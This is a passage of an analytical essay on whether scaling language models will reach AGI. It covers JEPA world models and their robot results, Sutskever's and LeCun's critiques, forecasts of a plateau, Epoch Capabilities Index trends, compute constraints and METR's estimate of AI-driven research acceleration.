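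Learning from experience can take a system beyond human knowledge, but it doesn't by itself make the system learn as quickly as a person. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager's 50 supervised hours of driving with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager would cover 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. That ratio overstates how much driving the cars needed to learn, because they could already drive for most of those miles, but it also leaves out the billions of miles they practised in simulation.

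### Sutskever and learning on the job

Sutskever sees slow learning as the central problem. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said current models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. This would explain why a model can win a programming competition and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce another.

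Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling up to 2025, and said the field was now back in the age of research, "just with big computers", as the publication Transformer quotes him. He expected current methods to keep improving but stall before reaching human-like learning, which he thought was five to 20 years away. He hasn't published the method his company is working on, so outsiders can't evaluate it.

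Developers can partly make up for poor generalisation by training on more kinds of task. The reinforcement learning experiments also showed some transfer, such as shortcuts that carried over from easy problems to harder ones. A company might therefore cover most valuable work without solving the generalisation problem, though it would spend more on each new skill.

That approach works less well for knowledge that exists only in one workplace. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so the model doesn't retain what it learns on the job unless other software stores it. According to The Decoder, continuous learning is among the weaknesses identified in the AAAI report. Patel had made the same point in June 2025, arguing that nobody would learn the saxophone from a teacher who sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next beginner,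 however good those instructions became.

A model can learn a lot within one long conversation, but only until its input is full. A person who reads and hears 150 words a minute takes in about 90,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A model taking in text at that rate would reach an input limit of a million tokens in about 11 working days. After that, the system has to summarise earlier material, search for it in stored records or discard it.

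Developers could instead keep training the model after its release. But training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since the 1980s. Developers would also have to test each updated model for safety again and stop one customer's secrets from reaching another.

None of this clearly requires a new network design. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models forgot less when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than by imitating examples, even when they learned the task equally well. Forgetting therefore depends partly on the training method. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that better storage of past reasoning can improve performance a lot while the parameters stay fixed. But the games in that benchmark are short compared with a job, and no published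 test has followed a model through a year of work to see whether it improves as an employee would.

### What counts as a new architecture

Companies now sell systems that combine a language model with search, a code interpreter, other tools and stored notes. It is hard to say whether these systems confirm or refute the critics' predictions.

| Position | Closest match in current systems | What is still missing |
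|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Models that write, run and revise programs | Human efficiency once training is counted |
| Marcus | Calculators, code interpreters and proof checkers | Symbolic machinery inside the network |
| Sutton and Silver | Reinforcement learning before release | Learning from the world after release |
| Sutskever | Long inputs and stored notes | Human-like generalisation from few examples |

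When o3 broke the record on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet said that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score, and that o3 represented a new approach. In July 2025, Marcus wrote that o3 and Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, because they did better with a code interpreter. Both points are defensible, but they also let critics avoid refutation by no longer counting a successful system as a language model, as described in the first section. Supporters of scaling can also avoid refutation, by calling every new technique scaling.

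ARC Prize found that Astra represented the ARC-AGI-3 games as logical rules in a shorthand it invented. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote search programs and planners. Both findings support Marcus's view that symbols are useful for reasoning. But they weaken the stronger claim that people must build symbolic machinery into a system, because a trained model produced the symbols itself.

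*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) distinguishes three views. The first is that current architectures need only more computation, data and refinement. The second is that the same kind of network also needs longer reasoning and reinforcement learning. The third is that systems that learn from simulated or physical environments should replace that network as the foundation. Most respondents to the AAAI survey apparently rejected the first view. Progress since the survey has come largely from the methods in the second, which the survey question didn't clearly cover.

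If "architecture" means the design of the neural network, the critics' claim is testable. It would gain support if a different design learned unfamiliar tasks from far fewer examples than a transformer trained with similar resources. But OpenAI doesn't publish the design of its leading models, so outsiders can't be sure how much Astra differs from a standard transformer.

If "architecture" means the whole system, the claim that a language model alone wouldn't be enough has largely come true. But it no longer implies a plateau, because developers have been adding the missing parts without starting again. *Position* (2026) argues for this approach, using agentic systems to overcome the diminishing returns of a single model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some researchers who consider scaling insufficient expect targeted innovations to close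 the gap.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats the search for a better architecture as an admission of failure. He quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor, the LSTM. But Altman could expect a much better design without believing that the current one will plateau. Marcus makes a stronger point about the change of tone, since Altman had claimed 14 months earlier that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI.

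Even if AGI needs a new architecture, that architecture may have an effect soon after it is invented. The blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres, so they could train a large version of a promising new design almost immediately. This assumes that the design would run well on chips bought for transformers and improve with size as reliably as transformers have, which researchers can find out only by building it.

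## LeCun's alternative and its results, 2022 to 2026

Unlike most critics of language models, LeCun has proposed a replacement and his research groups have built working versions of it. He described this design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in his 2022 position paper. By late 2026, JEPA models could plan a robot arm's movements and guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The published results don't extend to writing programs or proving theorems, except where researchers have added JEPA training to a language model.

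### How a JEPA learns

Like a language model, a JEPA learns by predicting one part of its data from another. But it predicts a representation of the missing part, a list of numbers that a neural network computes, rather than the missing pixels or words. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large video model this way at Meta. Each training step works as follows:

1. The training program hides parts of a video clip.
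2. One encoder turns the visible parts into a representation.
3. A second encoder turns the whole clip into a representation, which serves as the target.
4. A predictor takes the first encoder's output and the positions of the hidden parts, and predicts the target representation of those parts.
5. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the prediction closer to the target.

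The loss is the distance between the two:

loss = |P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)|

- x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, and m is the positions of the hidden parts.
- E and Ē are the two encoders.
- P is the predictor.

This loss favours representations that leave out whatever the predictor can't predict. Suppose a clip shows a ball rolling past a lamp that flickers at random. The representation consists of two numbers, the ball's position and the lamp's state (+1 for on, −1 for off). The predictor can learn to predict the ball's position, but any prediction it makes for the lamp will be off by at least 1 on average. If the encoder stops recording the lamp, that error disappears.

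Dropping such details saves the computation that a video generator uses to place each leaf on a tree. But an unpredictable detail can still matter. If the flickering lamp were a traffic light, a driver would need to know its state even though nobody could have predicted it from earlier in the clip.

### Preventing collapse

The simplest way to make every prediction correct is to give every input the same representation. The loss is then zero, and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs since 2022 has gone into preventing it.

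V-JEPA 2 sets the second encoder's parameters to a slowly updated average of the first encoder's instead of training them directly, so the targets can't quickly shift to match the predictions. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why. An earlier model, DINO-WM, avoids collapse by using a pretrained image encoder and keeping it fixed, so it can't learn a representation better suited to its own task. Another, PLDM, trains everything together but needs a loss with seven terms, which makes training unstable and hard to tune.

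*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, replaces such measures with one penalty, called SIGReg. It spreads the representations out so that they follow a bell curve in every direction. The training program picks about a thousand random directions, measures how far each representation lies along each one, and tests whether the results follow a bell curve. If the model has collapsed, all the representations lie at one point and the penalty is large. The full loss is:

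loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

Developers have to tune only λ, the weight of the penalty. A theorem from the 1930s guarantees that a set of points with the right shape in every direction also has the right shape overall.

LeJEPA made training simpler and more stable but didn't set records. A simple classifier correctly identified 77.1% of ImageNet photographs using representations from a 300-million-parameter LeJEPA model, and 78.5% using those from a model twice that size. Assran and colleagues, using a more powerful classifier, measured 86.1% for DINOv2, an image model that isn't a JEPA. DINOv2 was also trained on about a hundred times as many images, so the comparison is rough.

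SIGReg also misses one kind of collapse. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of real robot arms in which the room, lighting and objects change between clips. The background hardly changes within a clip, so it is the easiest thing to predict, and the encoder represented the background and ignored the arm. The representations were still well spread out because the backgrounds differed between clips, so SIGReg did not detect the problem, but the resulting plans were worthless. Zhang and colleagues fixed this with a third loss term, which trains the model to infer the robot's action from two consecutive representations. The model can't do this if the representations omit the arm. A JEPA that learns only by prediction may therefore need extra guidance about what to represent.

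### Planning with a world model

To plan, the system needs a predictor that takes an action as well as a representation, and predicts the representation that will follow. A person then supplies a picture of the goal, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is most like it:

choose a₁, …, a_H to minimise |ẑ_H − z_goal|

Here a₁ to a_H are the actions, ẑ_H is the predicted representation after all of them, and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel both search in this way:

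1. The system generates many action sequences at random.
2. The predictor computes where each sequence would lead.
3. The system keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal and generates new ones similar to them.
4. After several rounds, the robot carries out the start of the best plan.
5. The system takes a new picture and plans again.

V-JEPA 2's robot version tried 800 sequences in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 predicted futures for every action.

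To look several steps ahead, the predictor has to use its own predictions as input, so its errors accumulate. Assran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which LeCun considers fatal in language models. The new picture after each action keeps the errors from building up over the whole task, much as test results can help a coding agent correct its mistakes. But these pictures don't help the system judge a plan whose benefits appear only many steps later.

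### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on 62 hours of robot recordings. The recordings showed what the arm did but weren't labeled with the task or whether the arm succeeded. The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

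Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the full collection that their 62 hours came from.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
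| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, a score of 65% is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The difference is too large to confidently attribute to chance, so something about the grasping test probably made it harder.

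Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, an Nvidia video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video, and used it to plan a robot's actions in one of the laboratories. Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many possibilities, making it about 150 times faster per possibility. This is good evidence that planning is faster by predicting representations than by generating video, but weaker evidence that it works better, because V-JEPA 2's own developers adapted the rival model and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

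Assran and colleagues did much of the planning in these tests themselves. For picking up and placing an object, they gave V-JEPA 2 three pictures in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models planned only one action ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

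V-JEPA 2 doesn't show that a JEPA learns as efficiently as a child. It trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, by LeCun's count of waking hours. Comparing hours understates the child's experience, because the child sees in finer detail and can touch things. But a four-year-old can also do far more than V-JEPA 2, which was tested on tasks such as moving a cup.

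Increasing the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by one percentage point, and more than tripling the encoder's size added 1.5 points. These gains were modest, but the scores were already around 85%, which left limited room for improvement.

V-JEPA 2 was best at understanding motion. Shown a cooking video, it had to predict what the cook would do one second later. The correct action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time (averaged over types of action), compared with 27.6% for the best earlier model, which was built on a language model eight times its size. Accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead. V-JEPA 2 needed a language model to answer questions about videos in words. Assran and colleagues connected the two and got the best results of any system of that size on several tests. These results fit LeCun's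 view that words aren't the right foundation for understanding the physical world, but they also suggest that the two designs could end up as parts of one system.

### Smaller models and longer plans

LeWorldModel uses LeJEPA's penalty to train a complete world model from video frames and recorded actions. It has only 15 million parameters, and one graphics chip can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments. On Push-T, in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 18% more often than PLDM and also beat DINO-WM. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finished a full plan in less than a second.

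DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in a three-dimensional scene, and both rivals did better in the simplest environment, a pair of rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect SIGReg causes the two-room result, because it forces the representations to spread out in many directions, while an agent's position in a flat room takes only two numbers to describe.

To check whether the model had learned some physics, they also measured how far its predictions were from what happened next. The error jumped when an object suddenly appeared somewhere else, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. This may mean the model has learned that objects move continuously, or just that its representations record position more precisely than colour.

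LeWorldModel can plan only a short way ahead, so LeCun's group built H-JEPA, a version of the multi-level planner he has long called for. It stacks several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the next level down. The bottom level produces the actual movements.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze. With one level, the system is LeWorldModel.

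| Levels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 63% |

The lower levels recorded how the robot's legs were bent. The upper levels kept its position in the maze and lost much of the detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. Separate representations and planning at several levels both contributed to the improvement. When all three levels shared one kind of representation, the success rate was a little over half as high. When the three-level model used its abstract representation to measure the distance to the goal but planned at a single level, it succeeded 22% of the time.

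The method depends on having both fast and slow movements to separate. In the two object-handling environments, where everything moves at similar speeds, the upper levels didn't learn to drop detail. On Push-T, the three-level system did badly even with plenty of computation, probably because long-range predictions need long recordings and many were too short to use.

Zhang and colleagues used real robot data to compare the system's planned path with the path a human operator had taken. Adding a second level brought the two paths closer together, but no robot carried out the plans. The team names a test on a physical robot as a next step.

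*WARP-JEPA* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in this kind of layered planning when the system improves its plans by small adjustments. Each adjustment requires a long calculation through every step of the plan. The search can settle on a poor plan or exploit errors in the world model. A mistake at the top level gives every level below it the wrong goal, so each added level is another place where an error can start and spread.

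### JEPA applied to text

LeCun, Hai Huang and Balestriero have also tried JEPA training on language. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes their method, LLM-JEPA. LLM-JEPA treats an instruction in English and the code that carries it out as two views of the same thing, and trains a model to predict the representation of one from the other. This improved the results of further training for models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on several tests, including school maths problems and database queries. But the method needs text in matching pairs, and most text doesn't come that way.

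LLM-JEPA is an addition to a language model, which still learns to predict tokens and answers with them. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) improved LLM-JEPA's results on four datasets by having the model revisit stored training pairs. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) applies JEPA to language models and aims to help them learn more from less data. If such methods work at full scale, they would ease the shortage of text and help language models avoid a plateau.

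*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) offers an explanation for why JEPA hasn't become a standard way to train on text. The surroundings of a hidden patch in a photograph usually narrow down what it can contain, but a missing word can have several good answers with very different meanings. In "She was allergic to ___", the word could be "peanuts", "cats" or "penicillin". A predictor that must give one representation does best by averaging the three, and the average may not correspond to any of them. A language model avoids this problem by giving each word its own probability.

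When Dinh and Vo trained matching image and text versions of JEPA, the text version became unstable, its representations collapsed, and it did poorly on other tasks. They conclude that JEPA would have to allow for several possible answers to work for language. The same difficulty could arise in the physical world whenever an action has several distinct possible outcomes, such as a glass either breaking or not.

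Planning in a JEPA also requires a representation of the goal. That can be a photograph of a cup on a shelf, but nobody can supply the equivalent for a correct proof without already having the proof. To use this method for mathematics or law, the system would need another way to measure how close it is to a good answer, so it would still face the problem of checking. LeCun's 2022 design allows for other kinds of goal, but these experiments don't test them on abstract problems.

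### AMI Labs

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). According to Fortune (2025), he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember what they learn, reason and plan complex sequences of actions. In March 2026, AMI raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the deal valued AMI, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new investment.

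LeCun said at the time that AMI would release its first models "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Six months later, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still doing research and had no plans to announce products or a timetable (Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*). The company has published research, including H-JEPA, whose code is public. AMI's funding shows investors take LeCun's approach seriously, but not that it works.

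### Rival routes to physical skill

Other companies build what they call world models, but the term has several meanings. Some developers use it for systems that generate explorable scenes or video. LeCun says in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) that "world model" is turning into a buzzword.

Video generators can also predict the results of actions. General Intuition and the French laboratory Kyutai trained a model called MIRA on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reports that MIRA simulates a four-player match at 20 frames per second and responds to the players' controls. So generating video doesn't have to take minutes, at least for a single game.

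PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, combines the two approaches. It predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, then turns the result into video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the video lets its developers compare the predictions with what happens. Generating video also protects against collapse, since a model can't reconstruct different scenes from identical representations. AMI argues that generative methods don't work well on sensor data because so much of it is unpredictable, according to Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026).

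Runway, a video-generation company, has built a robot model called Praxis-1 on the same principle as V-JEPA 2, using plentiful video to make up for scarce robot data. Runway says robot developers can adapt the model to their own machines, in an essay that it sponsored and its co-chief executive co-wrote (Germanidis, in *Runway*). The essay describes the company's strategy and is not an independent test of the model.

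Robot models built on language models are a more direct challenge to LeCun. Developers take a model that already handles text and images and train it to output movements as well. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, output each movement as a short series of numbers, generated token by token like text. It succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which wasn't built on a language model. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a later model of this type, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data.

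So training on text and images from the web can improve a model's physical skills, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that language models are "completely helpless" in the physical world. LeCun could reply that these models also needed recordings of robots, and that they mostly react to what they see rather than predict the outcomes of different actions. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 only with Octo and Cosmos, so their results don't show how it would compare with RT-2 or π0.5 on the same robot with the same data.

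### LeCun's deadlines

LeCun has predicted at least twice when language models will be displaced, first at the World Economic Forum in Davos and then at a symposium at MIT.

| Date | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Today's kind of language model will last another three to five years. Within five, nobody sensible will use one as the central component of an AI system. | January 2028 to January 2030 |
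| October 2025 | World models will be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, and nobody sensible will use today's kind of language model. | October 2028 to October 2030 |

Neither forecast's deadline had passed by December 2026. Both would be wrong if the most widely used assistants and agents in late 2030 still relied mainly on models that generate tokens. They would be wrong even if a world model had succeeded in robotics, because LeCun was talking about AI systems in general.

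LeCun's wording leaves him some room, because "today's kind" of language model could exclude one with a different training method, and people could disagree about which part of a combined system is central. A fair test would define these terms in advance, for example by counting the part that chooses the system's next action as central. If a language model chooses the action and uses a world model as a tool, the language model is still central. If a world model compares possible actions and a language model only puts the result into words, LeCun is right.

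The deadlines are tight. If H-JEPA took as long as the transformer did to lead to a popular product, that product would arrive in October 2031. Developers may move faster this time, but a JEPA would first have to match language models at the office work and programming people now use them for. AMI has announced no product. LeCun could miss both deadlines and still be right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, since people may keep using them for work they do well.

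## Measured progress set against predictions of a plateau

LeCun's deadlines haven't passed, but we can already judge some other people's predictions. The best known is Marcus's 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title suggests that progress was about to stop, but GPT-4 came out a year later. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, a claim nobody has yet refuted.

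Marcus's 2022 essay opens with a prediction that overestimated AI progress. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus pointed out that it hadn't replaced a single radiologist.

The table adds forecasts from earlier sections and two more recent ones. Ord gave one in 2026, in an online discussion of his work on AI and computation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the other, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

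| Date | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton: deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years | It had replaced none by 2022 |
| 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | Progress continued, then sped up in 2024 |
| 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues: good text will run out by 2024 | Llama 3 alone used more than their estimate of the supply |
| 2024 | Villalobos and colleagues: datasets will keep growing 2.4-fold a year | The largest disclosed dataset of 2026 was 38% of the trend |
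| 2024 | Sutskever: gains from scaling up pretraining have plateaued | Progress sped up through reinforcement learning |
| 2025 | Epoch AI: reinforcement learning may catch up with the largest training runs within a year, and its growth will then slow | xAI seems to have caught up within months, but AI progress hadn't slowed by September 2026 |
| 2026 | Greenblatt: a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year | METR estimated about 1.9 times at Anthropic |
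| 2026 | Ord: "appreciable slowing" from 2027 | Not yet due |

These are selected examples, so the number of misses on each side means little. But several forecasters were roughly right about one ingredient of progress and would have been wrong to extend their conclusion to AI as a whole. Hinton made a similar mistake, since reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

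Judging such predictions takes a measure that stays useful for years, and models soon score near 100% on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores per model, according to Epoch AI (2026). The underlying method, which Epoch AI developed with Google DeepMind researchers and presents in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

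score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- a determines how sharply scores rise with capability.

Epoch AI fits C, D and a to all the known scores together, so it can compare two models that were never given the same test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a is 0.1 and the best model gains 15 points on the index every year. If it starts at 50% on a benchmark, its score rises to 82% after one year, 95% after two and 99% after three. Anyone who followed only this benchmark would think progress had almost stopped. The index avoids that problem as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests. A steady rise in the index means only that models are getting through harder benchmarks at a steady rate, and their usefulness could be growing faster or slower.

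### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that set a record when they came out, using data from 1 September 2026. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the records have stayed close to the line:

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend at that date |
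|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

GPT-6 Astra followed in September with a score of 166, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The record therefore rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

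The date of the acceleration is less certain. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI puts it in April 2024, and *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives rates of about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, too late to have caused a change in April. The scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, so the earlier rate is hard to estimate. Epoch AI found a similar change in some other measures, including METR's time horizons. None of these analyses shows a slowdown.

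The newest score is above the trend. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, but they call the score "just one data point". The September trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Epoch AI has since changed its method, and the same newsletter gives Astra 169 instead of 166. If the change also raised Fable 5.2's score by about three points, the model is about three points above the trend, not six.

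Scores on a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis also rose in November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra had a little over two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.

As with the o3 preview, the last few points seem to cost the most. Fable 5.2 leads that index with 65 at its maximum setting, where each task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. One setting lower, it scores 62, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

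### What the index leaves out

Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which show differences that a single score does not. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

A more serious gap is that few benchmarks include work that is hard to test, so the index could keep rising even if models stopped improving at such work. Mowshowitz reports that most users' feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its high scores. They found that it solved very hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. His evidence is a summary of online reactions rather than a controlled study, but it describes a fault that the index wouldn't detect.

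Anthropic found something similar when teams of biologists used Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, to draft research plans. The model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work.

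In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on the blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls the same model "almost" an AGI. But he defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and acknowledges that this excludes physical work and most actual jobs, because computer work is only part of them.

The index also omits physical skill, although language models are improving at controlling simulated robots. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots. These results are evidence against a ceiling on language models in physical tasks, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to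 handle, such as slippery surfaces and worn parts.

### Replacing one source of progress with another

Supporters of scaling reply that whenever one source of progress has weakened, developers have found another. When bigger models brought smaller gains, developers trained them on more text, then turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Methods also keep improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

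The index supports this reply for 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, scored 137.6, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning training. But o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. If the older trend had continued, the record in November 2026 would be about 146 instead of 174. We can't be sure it would have continued, because developers moved their money to reasoning models.

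The weakness of the reply is that past replacements don't guarantee another. Suppose we count three of them: more text, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A simple rule for estimating probabilities from a short record, Laplace's rule of succession, gives (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). After three successes in three attempts, the next replacement has a probability of 4/5, or 80%. The chance that the next three all arrive in time is:

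4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 4/7, or about 57%

The rule initially assumes that every success rate is equally likely, and counting the replacements differently would change the answer. Still, a record this short can't support much confidence about the next decade. The replacements have also become narrower, since reinforcement learning works best where developers can check the answers. The reply is strongest when it names the next source of progress, which could be more computation or AI's own contribution to research.

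### Limits on computation

Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of chips. Even if quarterly additions stopped growing, total capacity would continue to rise.

Money may become the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year. For the computation added each year to keep growing 2.5-fold annually, spending on it must grow by 2.5/1.35, or about 1.85 times a year. After four years, annual spending would be nearly 12 times as high, so a company now spending $100 billion a year would need to spend almost $1.2 trillion. Investors will fund that only if revenue grows too, which depends on the models becoming more useful.

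Data centres also need electricity, and chip factories take years to build. In *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extended the trends in computation, power and data to 2030 and concluded that developers could probably overcome each obstacle. That makes a forced halt before 2030 less likely, but the investment may still not pay off.

Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for part of the growth in training computation. Suppose a developer wants a model ready on a certain date. A run of L years must start L years earlier, with the chips and methods available then. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, the value of the run is proportional to:

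L × e^(−gL)

A longer training run does more computation, but to finish by a given date it must start earlier, with older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, the best length for a run is 1/g years. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. A 15-month run finishing on the same date would accomplish 17% less. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach the limit on useful length in about May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

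If training computation grows fourfold a year, keeping runs the same length would cut that growth to about 2.9-fold unless developers add chips faster. This slowdown gives some support to Ord's date. If faster research improved methods ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best run would last less than five months, because the gains from waiting for better methods would come sooner.

### AI's contribution to AI research

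METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

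The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Some of Anthropic's acceleration was probably catching up, since its best model was three points behind the record on Epoch AI's index in November 2025 and Anthropic set the record the following June.

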